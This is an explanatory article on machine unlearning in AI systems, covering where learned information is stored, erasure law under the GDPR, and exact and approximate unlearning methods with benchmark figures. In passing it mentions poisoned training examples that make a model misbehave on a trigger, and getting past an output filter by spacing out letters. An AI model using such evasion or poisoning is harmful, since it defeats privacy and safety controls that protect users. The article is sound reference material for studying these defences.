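# Machine unlearning and memory wiping: how an AI system's learned changes are erased, and why some are never saved

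## Where an AI system keeps what it has learned

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Early work responded to the European Union's "right to be forgotten", and researchers have since turned to copyrighted text, dangerous knowledge and bad training data as well. People who run AI systems also have the opposite problem, when a correction or safety rule they meant to keep disappears. Both problems depend on where the system stores the change, and a modern AI system can store changes in many places.

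Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on a large language model. Its engineers trained the model further on old support records, some of which contain one customer's address, 14 Mill Lane. The assistant also keeps notes about customers between conversations, and one note contains the same address. A supervisor types into the chat that the assistant must never email anyone outside the company. A week later, the customer asks the company to erase the address.

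The company now wants to erase the address and keep the rule. If nobody intervenes, roughly the opposite will happen, because the address is stored in two durable places, while the rule exists only in a conversation that has already ended.

### Weights and the training step

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers that stay fixed during use, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model behaves.

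Training sets the weights, one small step at a time. In each step the training program takes a batch of text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next. Suppose the batch includes the words "The customer lives at 14 Mill Lane", and after "14" the model gives "Mill" a probability of 2%. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. A confident and correct prediction would have a loss near zero. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Last comes the update, which moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

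new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient entry of 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.79995. Adjusting all the weights this way might raise the probability of "Mill" from 2% to 3% and lower the loss to 3.5. Real training programs use refinements of this rule. Developers first pretrain the model with a huge number of these steps on general text, then fine-tune it with fewer steps on narrower material, such as support records.

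Erasing a learned fact, such as a person's address, from a model's weights is hard because no single weight stores it. The training step that taught the address changed a vast number of weights, and later steps on other records changed the same weights again, starting from the values that step had left. Even an engineer who had logged the address's own updates could not simply subtract them, because every later gradient would have been slightly different without them.

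### The places a change can sit

An engineer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by freezing them and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program applies on top. In the common low-rank design (LoRA), the adapter for a weight matrix *W* consists of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Engineers normally store the adapter in its own file. If the support company had put its fine-tuning into an adapter, it could remove the adapter to get the original model back. It could not do this as easily if someone had permanently added *BA* to *W* and deleted the separate file.

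Other changes involve no training. The context window is the text that a model can read at one time, meaning the conversation so far and whatever the surrounding software adds. The supervisor's rule works only because its words are in that text when the model produces a reply, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

Several of the system's other stores also work through the context window. The operator's system prompt, a standing set of instructions, goes in at the start of every conversation. Agent memory is a set of records that the assistant stores outside its weights and reads in later sessions. A retrieval index is a searchable version of the company's documents. The software picks passages from it that seem relevant and pastes them into the context window. So a model can give out the address 14 Mill Lane without having learned it, by copying it from a note. Some settings work without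 going through the context window. If the operator configures the email tool to reject outside addresses, the rule holds whether or not the model reads it.

| Place | Does a change survive the session? | Who can alter it? | When is a change unsaved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, once on disk | The developer; with open weights, anyone, in their own copy | Training stops before the program writes the new numbers to a file |
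| Adapter | Yes, as a separate file | Whoever runs the fine-tuning or loads the file | Nobody writes the file (if the server later starts without it, a saved adapter has no effect either) |
| Configuration (system prompt, settings) | Yes | The operator | Someone edits the running copy but not the stored one |
| Context window | No, unless something stores the text | The user, the operator, and any tool or document whose text goes in | Always, until something copies the text elsewhere |
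| Agent memory | Yes | The assistant; often the user and operator too | The assistant replies "noted" but writes no record |
| Retrieval index | Yes | Whoever maintains the documents and rebuilds the index | Someone changes a document but does not rebuild the index |
| Cache (temporary copies kept for speed) | Sometimes, until it expires | The serving software; the operator can clear it | The copy exists only in working memory, or expires |
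| Saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) | Yes | Anyone with write access to the storage | The change came after the last save |

In every row, "unsaved" basically means that the change affects the running system but is not stored in the place the system will next start from.

Information also moves between these places. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), represents an AI application as a graph of components such as models, adapters, caches and memories. An arrow joins two components if information can pass from one to the other by copying, summarizing or synchronizing. The support company's assistant, for example, might read the address from its memory and include it in a call summary, which is then stored in a log that engineers use for the next round of fine-tuning. A request to erase the address therefore has to cover the original,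 anything the system derived from it, and any copy that somebody could use to restore it. Some of those copies may be outside the company's control. If the company passed the address to a courier, Xu and colleagues would not count the courier's statement that it has deleted the address as verified removal.

### Four things the company could do about the address

The company could delete the note. Deletion, the natural operation for agent memory, removes a record stored outside the model's weights. The fine-tuned model may still produce the address when asked, and information may also survive as residue in summaries, related records, caches or copies.

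It could instead add a filter that blocks any reply containing "14 Mill Lane", or train the model to decline questions about where customers live. Both methods are forms of suppression, which aims to stop the model from stating information it still stores. A user may get past the filter by asking for the address with the letters spaced out, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

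To revert the model, the company would load the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning. Those weights never contained the address, unless it also appeared in the pretraining data. The model would lose everything else it learned from the fine-tuning, such as the company's refund policy, and the note in memory would remain.

Unlearning aims to remove only the address. The engineers would divide the training examples into a forget set, here the records with the address, and a retain set, which is everything else. They would then change the weights so that the model resembles the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set. That reference could still state the refund policy and would have no particular tendency to refuse to discuss Mill Lane, which is one way to tell unlearning from suppression. Many papers use the word more loosely. Xu and colleagues call any attempt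 to remove a target by changing parameters "parametric unlearning", but they warn that a change in the parameters does not by itself show that the removal succeeded. They use "system-level unlearning" for removal that an operator coordinates across the weights, memories, caches and other stores.

No single one of these operations clears the address from both the weights and the memory, so the company would need a combination. It would also need the result to last. Persistence is the question of whether a removal, or a safety change, still holds after later updates, compression or use. Xu and colleagues write it into their criterion for success, which has three conditions:

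*V* ≤ *ε*, *Q* ≥ *η*, *D* ≤ *κ*

Here *V* measures how much influence the address still has, *Q* how well the system does the work it should still do, and *D* how far its other behavior has shifted. The tester sets limits for all three in advance. All three conditions must hold at every scheduled test time, and the condition on *V* must also hold for every route by which the address could come out, under every form of attack on the test list. An assistant that passes on Monday but repeats the address after next month's fine-tuning has failed. A full pass covers only the routes and times the tester thought to include.

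### Why people want information removed

Privacy is only one reason to erase what a model has learned. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles without permission, and a rights holder who wins such a case may want the text removed from the model as well as the training files. Safety researchers want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, from models that the public can use. Developers also find faults in their own data, such as wrong labels, outdated facts, or poisoned examples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave when triggered.

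Some of these motives fit the definition of unlearning better than others. The support company can search its records for 14 Mill Lane and get a usable forget set, but nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Xu and colleagues point out that a request about a fact or a capability may concern training records that no one can identify. In that case, it is hard even to specify the retrained reference.

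The legal basis for the customer's request is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce it. The EDPB, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), lists six grounds for erasure, any one of which is enough:

- the organization no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
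- the person withdraws consent and the organization has no other legal ground;
- the person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

An organization can refuse to erase personal data on grounds of freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. A customer who has closed an account could probably request erasure. Tax law might require the company to keep an invoice with the customer's address on it, but that would hardly justify keeping the address in a training set.

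Organizations struggle to comply with the right to erasure even when no AI is involved. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned many kinds of organizations about erasure, and 764 organizations replied. The authorities rated overall compliance "average" and identified seven recurring problems, including deletion from back-ups. AI developers also face this problem, in addition to those specific to AI, because a saved checkpoint is a back-up of a model's weights.

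### What regulators say about trained models

Article 17 applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB (2024) held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must examine each claim of anonymity separately.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, state that with current techniques "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. The draft makes its strongest recommendations about sensitive categories, such as health and political opinion, where a developer has scraped such data unintentionally despite precautions. If the data appear in a model's output, the developer should stop that output at once, for example with stronger filters. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning, and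 the board adds that algorithms able to guarantee deletion might one day replace filters or retraining. A home address is not in itself a sensitive category, so this passage would not settle the customer's request.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, distinguishes training data from models in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance that predates the UK's 2025 changes to data-protection law. An organization that erases someone's training records does not have to erase the models it trained on them, unless a model contains the data or allows someone to infer them. Some older kinds of model store a few training examples by design, and erasing those examples may require retraining or deleting the whole model. If a model leaks data by accident, the ICO says erasure may be "difficult or impossible", and an organization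 may be unable to tell whether a request has any basis without evidence from the person concerned. Few people can show what a company's weights contain, so the person making the request is in a weak position.

The ICO took a firmer position in December 2024, after consulting on generative AI. Developers had told it that retraining a model to erase one person's data was impractical and that output filters should be enough. Civil-society groups argued that developers should retrain models that break the law. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* states that filters may not be sufficient, because they leave the data in the model, and that organizations must be able to carry out requests on the trained model itself if it contains personal data. The submissions on machine unlearning dealt mainly with theory, not current practical use.

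In October 2026 the ICO reported that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes to their data-protection practices. *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the regulator's test for when UK law may apply to a model. The law may apply if personal data are embedded in the model in a way that could let someone single out a person, link records about them, or extract the data. Developers must offer effective ways to exercise rights, including erasure, and cannot use technical complexity as an excuse. But erasure does not seem to have been the ICO's main concern. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), by another law firm, TLT, lists the areas the ICO concentrated on, and the only individual rights it includes are access and objection. The ICO acknowledges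 that current training methods for these models make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and it is raising the matter with the UK government.

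## Exact unlearning: retraining without the data

The most reliable way for the support company to get 14 Mill Lane out of its model's weights is to remove the records containing the address from the training data and train again from the start, but this is also the most expensive way. Researchers studying exact unlearning look for training methods that give the same guarantee with less work.

Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term "machine unlearning" and proposed a shortcut for learning algorithms that need only a small number of totals from the training data. A simple spam filter, for example, might estimate how often spam contains the word "prize" from two counts, the 300 spam messages that contain the word and the 1,000 spam messages overall. To unlearn one of the 300, the filter's owner changes 300/1,000 to 299/999, the same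 figure retraining would give. Cao and Yang applied the method to a copy of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Unlearning took just under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

Neural networks have no such totals, because each training step depends on the ones before it. For algorithms that learn in steps, Cao and Yang proposed subtracting the record's contribution from the final state and then training a little more until the model settles. This works well if the model can settle into only one state. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) object that over the many steps a deep network needs, the result can drift arbitrarily far from what retraining would produce.

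### What counts as exact

Two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights, since the program starts from random values and shuffles the records. So the retrained reference is really a whole range of possible models, some more probable than others, and the definition of exact unlearning compares probabilities. In the version that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give, *R* is the retain set and Θ_R is the model that comes out of training on *R*. The unlearning procedure takes the fully trained model and the forget set, and produces a new model, Θ′. Unlearning is exact if, for every training set and every forget set,

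distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R

Someone who ran both procedures a million times would then find no statistical difference between the two piles of models.

The usual approximate version allows a small difference. For every set *S* of possible models, it requires

Pr[Θ′ in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R in *S*] + δ

Pr[Θ_R in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ′ in *S*] + δ

*S* stands for any property that an observer could test, such as "gives 'Mill' a probability above 50% after '14'". Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more probable the property may be in one pile than in the other, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for rare cases where the ratio exceeds that limit. If 2% of retrained models have the property, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, at most about 5.4% of unlearned models may have it. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives the exact definition again. The inequality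 has to hold in both directions because an observer could also identify an unlearned model by its unusually poor predictions about Mill Lane.

Weights that are numerically close to retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple model that has a separate weight for each record, which stays at zero if the record was never in the training data. A procedure that shrinks one of these weights from 0.8 to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the record was there.

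### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning possible by limiting in advance how far any record's influence can spread. They call their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Suppose the company also wants a classifier that sorts messages into billing, delivery and complaints, and has 100,000 records to train it on.

1. The company splits the records at random into 10 shards of 10,000, with each record in only one shard.
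2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the ten models exchange no information during training.
3. Within each shard, it divides the records into, say, five slices. It trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on up to all five, and saves a checkpoint after each stage.
4. When a message arrives, all ten models classify it and the majority wins.

If the address is in slice 4 of shard 7, the company deletes the record, loads shard 7's checkpoint from the end of slice 3, and repeats the last two training stages. The other nine models were never trained on the address. The result is exact because no computation that produced the current weights used the record, provided the company also deletes the old checkpoints saved after slice 3.

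Without slicing, one request costs about a tenth of full retraining. Savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If ten requests fall on random shards, any given shard escapes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so on average the company has to retrain 65% of the shards. For *N* records, *S* shards and *K* requests handled together, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of records to retrain on as

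*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K*

which is about 65,100 here. Handling the ten requests one at a time would mean ten retrainings of about 10,000 records each, as much work as one full retraining. With 30 requests in a batch the share of affected shards reaches 96%, which fits the finding that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard. A single customer could also cause the 65% figure, if ten records with the same address were scattered at random, so it would make sense to keep each customer's records in one shard.

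Slicing reduces the average computation needed to retrain a shard by at most a third, however many slices are used. With five slices, the average request still takes 73% as much computation as retraining the whole shard. Deleting a record from an early slice means repeating nearly all the training, and even a record in a late slice requires repeating the later stages, which are the longest. Slicing did not reduce accuracy in the experiments, but the extra checkpoints take up storage.

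Sharding can greatly reduce accuracy. Using 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photos of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, they processed 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photos with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting every shard from a model pretrained on public data closed most of the gap in a test with 100 categories, but the guarantee then covers only training after the pretraining.

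*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee holds only if deletion requests do not depend on the models that the company has released. This condition fails if customers try the classifier and then ask for erasure because of how it treated them. The original random split into shards affected the classifier's answers, so it also affects which records remain, whereas a fresh training run would split the remaining records independently of how they came to remain. Choosing the shards independently of one another, so that a record may be in several or none, allows a guarantee that covers these requests too.

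### Certified removal for simple models

For some models the company could skip retraining and calculate the correction. Guo and colleagues do this for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Their training minimizes

*L*(*w*) = sum of the losses on all *n* records + (λ*n*/2) × ‖*w*‖² + *b* · *w*

Here *w* is the list of weights. The middle term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The company draws *b*, a list of random numbers, once, before training.

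At the trained weights *w*\*, the pulls of all the records and the other two terms balance, and the slope of *L* is zero. Taking one record away upsets the balance. Guo and colleagues restore it, at least approximately, with a single Newton step:

new *w* = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ

Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss plus its share of the penalty, and *H* (the Hessian) measures how fast the gradient of the remaining loss changes as the weights move. In a model with one weight, if Δ is 0.5 and *H* is 50, the weight moves by 0.5/50 = 0.01. This update gives exactly the same weights as retraining if the loss is squared error, but only approximately the same weights for other losses. The remaining loss then still has a small gradient, which could reveal something about the deleted record.

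The random term *b* hides that clue. It tilted the loss in an unknown direction before training began, so an observer cannot tell whether a small leftover slope comes from the deleted record or from the tilt. This gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. Each removal uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the company has to retrain. Adding more noise increases the budget but lowers accuracy. When classifying scenes in photos, Guo and colleagues could make more than 10,000 removals before retraining by letting accuracy fall from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, against 124 seconds for training. Unusual records, such as oddly drawn digits, were harder to remove than typical ones because they had moved the weights further.

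The proof needs a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl. With the penalty on large weights, such a loss has only one lowest point, where retraining would end, and the leftover slope measures how far the Newton step has missed it. A deep network's loss has many valleys, so retraining might end in a different valley from the current weights, and a slope near zero would not reveal this. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported. They get around the problem, as was done for the scene classifier, by freezing a network pretrained on public data and training only a linear layer on top, which confines the removals to that layer.

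### Why the weights cannot prove it

SISA and certified removal both rely on the company doing what it says. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a customer or regulator can't get proof of this by inspecting the weights, because the same weights could have come from different data.

Their argument starts from the fact that a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. Two records with gradient entries of 0.2 and 0.6 for a weight move it as far as two records with entries of 0.3 and 0.5. So a company that trained on the address could look for a batch without it that gives nearly the same average, and claim it had used that batch all along. The same model, with the same weights, would then count as both unlearned and not unlearned.

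A training log does not prove that a model was trained without the data either. Suppose the company hands over every intermediate checkpoint and the batch that led from each one to the next, and an auditor repeats the steps to see whether they match. The auditor must accept small mismatches, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues call swapping batches within that tolerance "forging", and they prove that it gets easier as batches get larger. They also tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For steps that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the best match. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and real weights after a step was typically about one millionth. These were individual steps in a tiny model, and a stricter check might catch the forgeries, but the company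 could work from the whole genuine log while preparing the false one.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check the procedure itself. This also applies to certified removal, where Guo's theorem still holds but an outsider needs evidence that the company ran the algorithm it describes. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities could audit the code for SISA. That would show that the method is sound, but not that the company used it on the right data.

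A convincing record would need at least two parts. The first is verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a particular calculation used particular inputs. The second is evidence of where the data came from and how the company chose each batch, because the company could otherwise forge a batch and then run a genuine calculation on it. For instance, an outside party might fix the contents of the training set and the random order of the batches before training starts. Thudi and colleagues leave the exact requirements to future work. They expect such checks to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could carry them out on users' behalf.

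### Large language models and separable fine-tuning

Almost none of this works for a large language model's pretraining. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive at billions of parameters, and sharding as rarely practical because it needs a special training pipeline and much more storage. A developer cannot add shards to a model that is already trained. Voting among ten models would also require running all ten for every token of a reply. Certified removal fails because the loss is non-convex. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review the main families of methods that adjust a trained model's weights and find none that matches a model retrained without the data.

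Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training a model from scratch, and exact unlearning becomes practical again if the developer trains separate components on separate data. Suppose the support company works for 500 client businesses and trains one adapter for each on a frozen base model. If no adapter's training uses another client's records, the company can remove one client's data exactly by deleting that client's adapter, or remove a single address by retraining one adapter without it. But the company then has 500 adapters to manage, and each has learned from only one client's records.

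Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, combine the pieces into one model and can still take them apart. They fine-tune the base model separately on each client's data, record the change in the weights, τ, and add up the changes:

merged model = base + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₅₀₀

The company does not store each client's change separately. When client 2 leaves, the company repeats the fine-tuning on client 2's data to obtain τ₂ again, then subtracts it. Apart from rounding, the result is the model it would have built from the other 499 clients. This takes one small fine-tuning run, whereas a model trained on the pooled data would have to be retrained on the data of all the remaining clients.

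The repeated run must give the same τ₂ as before, so the company needs the same random seed, software and hardware, and operations that always round the same way. It also needs the data, so if it deletes the customer's training records on receiving the request, before doing the subtraction, it can no longer unlearn them this way.

Simple merging also loses accuracy as the number of clients grows. Other researchers had reduced the loss with masks, which pick out the merged weights that matter for one client. But they calculated each mask from the merged model, so every mask depends on every client and one deletion means recalculating them all. Kuo and colleagues instead assign each weight a random sign, plus or minus, before training, and allow fine-tuning to move the weight only in that direction. A client's mask is the list of weights that moved, which depends only on that client's data.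 In tests with up to 2,500 merged models, this raised accuracy by 5% to 80% over simple merging, and unlearning took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods. The base models had 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Storage also grows with the number of clients, because each mask takes one bit per weight. The weight itself takes 32 bits, so 2,500 masks need about 78 times the space of the model.

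Merging adapters does not by itself make unlearning exact. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also merges adapters, in models that handle images as well as text, but each adapter comes from training the model to forget something it had already learned. Those adapters are approximate, so the merged result is too. Kuo and colleagues' method can remove only data that went through their fine-tuning procedure. If a web page in the pretraining data gave the customer's address as 14 Mill Lane, the base model might still produce it after the company subtracted all 500 changes.

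## Approximate unlearning: training a model to forget

If the address came from the pretraining data, the support company can still train the finished model a little further to make it less likely to output the address. This is approximate unlearning, and most work on large language models uses it because it takes little computing power. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, needed only two graphics processors to do it on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the method doesn't guarantee that the resulting model matches the retrained reference, and the company can only find out how close it is by testing.

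### A forget loss and a retain loss

Most methods minimize the sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss, computed on the forget set, falls as the model gets worse at producing the target. The retain loss, computed on other text, rises if the model's output there gets worse or simply changes. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Xu and colleagues include an optional third term that penalizes large changes to the model's weights.

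The retain loss is usually either the ordinary next-token loss on retained text or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Both must be computed on some text. Running through a whole pretraining set to remove one address is impractical, and a company that downloaded its base model has probably never seen that set. Xu and colleagues note that a method must then find a substitute or drop the retain loss. In practice the "retain set" is a sample or a stand-in, such as Wikipedia articles, and knowledge that this text does not draw on has little protection.

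Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) sort forget losses by what they act on. Some change the probability of particular text, as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization do. Some move the model's whole distribution over next tokens toward a chosen distribution. Others act on the activations inside the network, as representation misdirection does.

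### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. The program computes the same gradient as in ordinary training and then moves the weights the other way:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient

One way to make a model forget certain records is to run its training on them in reverse. This only approximately undoes the training, because the gradients at the model's current weights differ from the original ones.

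Gradient ascent has no natural end, unlike ordinary training, where the loss cannot fall below zero. If the model gives "Mill" a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. At 1% it is 4.6, at one in a billion it is 20.7, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. A retrained reference might give "Mill" a probability of 0.01%, a loss of 9.2, but nothing in the formula stops the program there, so it keeps raising the loss.

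The push also gets stronger as the model forgets. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If *p* is the right token's probability, the gradient of ln *p* with respect to that token's score is 1 − *p*. When *p* is 90% the push is 0.1, and when *p* is nearly zero the push is nearly 1. In ordinary training this factor makes the steps shrink as the predictions improve, but in gradient ascent a record the model has already forgotten keeps pushing on the weights at nearly full strength. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

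The weights that produce "Mill" also produce everything else, so the whole model gets worse. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They measured it on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference, and the usual pass mark is 0.05. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then got drastically worse, even with a retain loss added. With 20 authors to forget, it never passed. Models unlearned this way tend to repeat words or produce gibberish.

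An engineer could try to stop training at the right moment, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that moment came. Measuring forget quality also requires the retrained reference model, which a real company would not have.

A simple alternative is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This loss is bounded below, so training is more stable. But the trained models also answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Even when the method works, it is closer to suppression than unlearning, because a model retrained without the forget set would make up a fluent wrong answer.

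### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. NPO treats each forget-set answer as rejected and uses no preferred answer.

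The program needs the forget set and a frozen copy of the original model. For each answer, let *p* be the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, and *q* the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

(2/β) × ln(1 + (*p*/*q*)^β)

where β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. At the start *p* equals *q*, so with β = 0.1 the loss is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. As *p* shrinks toward zero, the loss also shrinks toward zero and can go no lower.

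The gradient of this loss is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *q*^β)

With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, (*p*/*q*)^0.1 is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the weight is 0.54. After a drop of 50, the ratio term is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and the weight is about 0.013. For an answer of 25 tokens, a drop of 50 means the average token has become about seven times less probable. By then the answer has almost no further effect on the model's parameters, while answers the model still remembers continue to change them. A smaller β delays the damping, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

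NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In the same simple classifier under NPO, the weights' distance from their starting values grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would make the weights drift 100 times as far under gradient ascent, but only about twice as far under NPO.

On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that could forget 20 authors with a passing score while keeping most of the model's general ability. With the weight on the retain loss adjusted, it also passed when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors. They were surprised that raising this weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, so the model gives well-formed answers with the wrong names, much as the retrained reference model does. Raising the weight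 further, to 5, made forgetting worse.

The weak point of NPO is that the ratio *p*/*q* measures how far the model has moved from where it started, without indicating where the retrained reference would be. The damping may therefore come too late for one answer and too early for another. Log-probabilities also add up over tokens, so a long answer reaches a drop of 50 after a much smaller change per token than a short one.

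SimNPO, a later variant, drops the frozen copy and divides the answer's log-probability by its length. In the simplest setting, its loss for an answer of *n* tokens is (2/β) × ln(1 + *p*^(β/*n*)), which depends on the average probability per token. Weighted gradient ascent applies a similar damping to each token separately, according to the model's current confidence in it. AltPO brings back the preferred answers used in DPO, and for these it uses plausible false answers that the model itself wrote.

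### Representation misdirection

When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, there is often no particular answer to make less probable. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also introduced a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), that uses documents about a subject and needs no questions or answers. The forget set for biology, for example, consisted of relevant research papers, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

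RMU acts on activations, the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next for each token. Before training, the program draws a random vector **u** of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The engineer picks one layer and a scaling factor *c*. Averaged over tokens, the two losses are

forget loss = ‖new activation − *c***u**‖² on forget text

retain loss = ‖new activation − original activation‖² on retain text

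and the total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, as before. Suppose the layer passed on only two numbers per token, where a real model has thousands. If **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of forget text with the activation (0.3, −1.2) contributes 5.7² + 9.2², or about 117, to the forget loss. Training drives that toward zero by moving the activation to (6, 8), regardless of which token it was. The later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal. Only the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it change.

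The vector has to stay fixed. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond forgetting* that if the program drew a new vector at every step, the pushes would point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the activations would remain aligned with the original model's.

In the original experiments, RMU looked precise. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology and lost two points on MMLU.

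This is unlearning in a loose sense. A model that had never read those papers would process their words normally, whereas an RMU model produces abnormal activations when it reads them and may then write incoherent text. *The WMDP Benchmark* concedes that because RMU changes only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

Using the same layer for everything is another weakness. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors and a reference model trained without ten of them. As the reference was about to predict the next token of an answer about those ten, they replaced its activation at one layer with the fine-tuned model's activation from the same layer. On its own, the reference got 61% of the tokens right, presumably because much of any answer is predictable English. With the copied activation it got 100%. So the answer was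 already complete at some middle layer, and the later layers only had to convert it into output. That layer varied widely between inputs, so a fixed layer will suit some facts and not others. Their unlearning method, also called TULIP, estimates the layer separately for each token it has to forget.

### How the methods compare

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on one task, making a 1-billion-parameter model forget 20 TOFU authors, and allowed each method 27 tuning trials. It scored forgetting, privacy and utility from 0 to 1. Forgetting measures how little of the target the model can still produce. Privacy measures how closely the model matches the retrained reference under tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. Utility covers general ability and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low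 if any one of them is low.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

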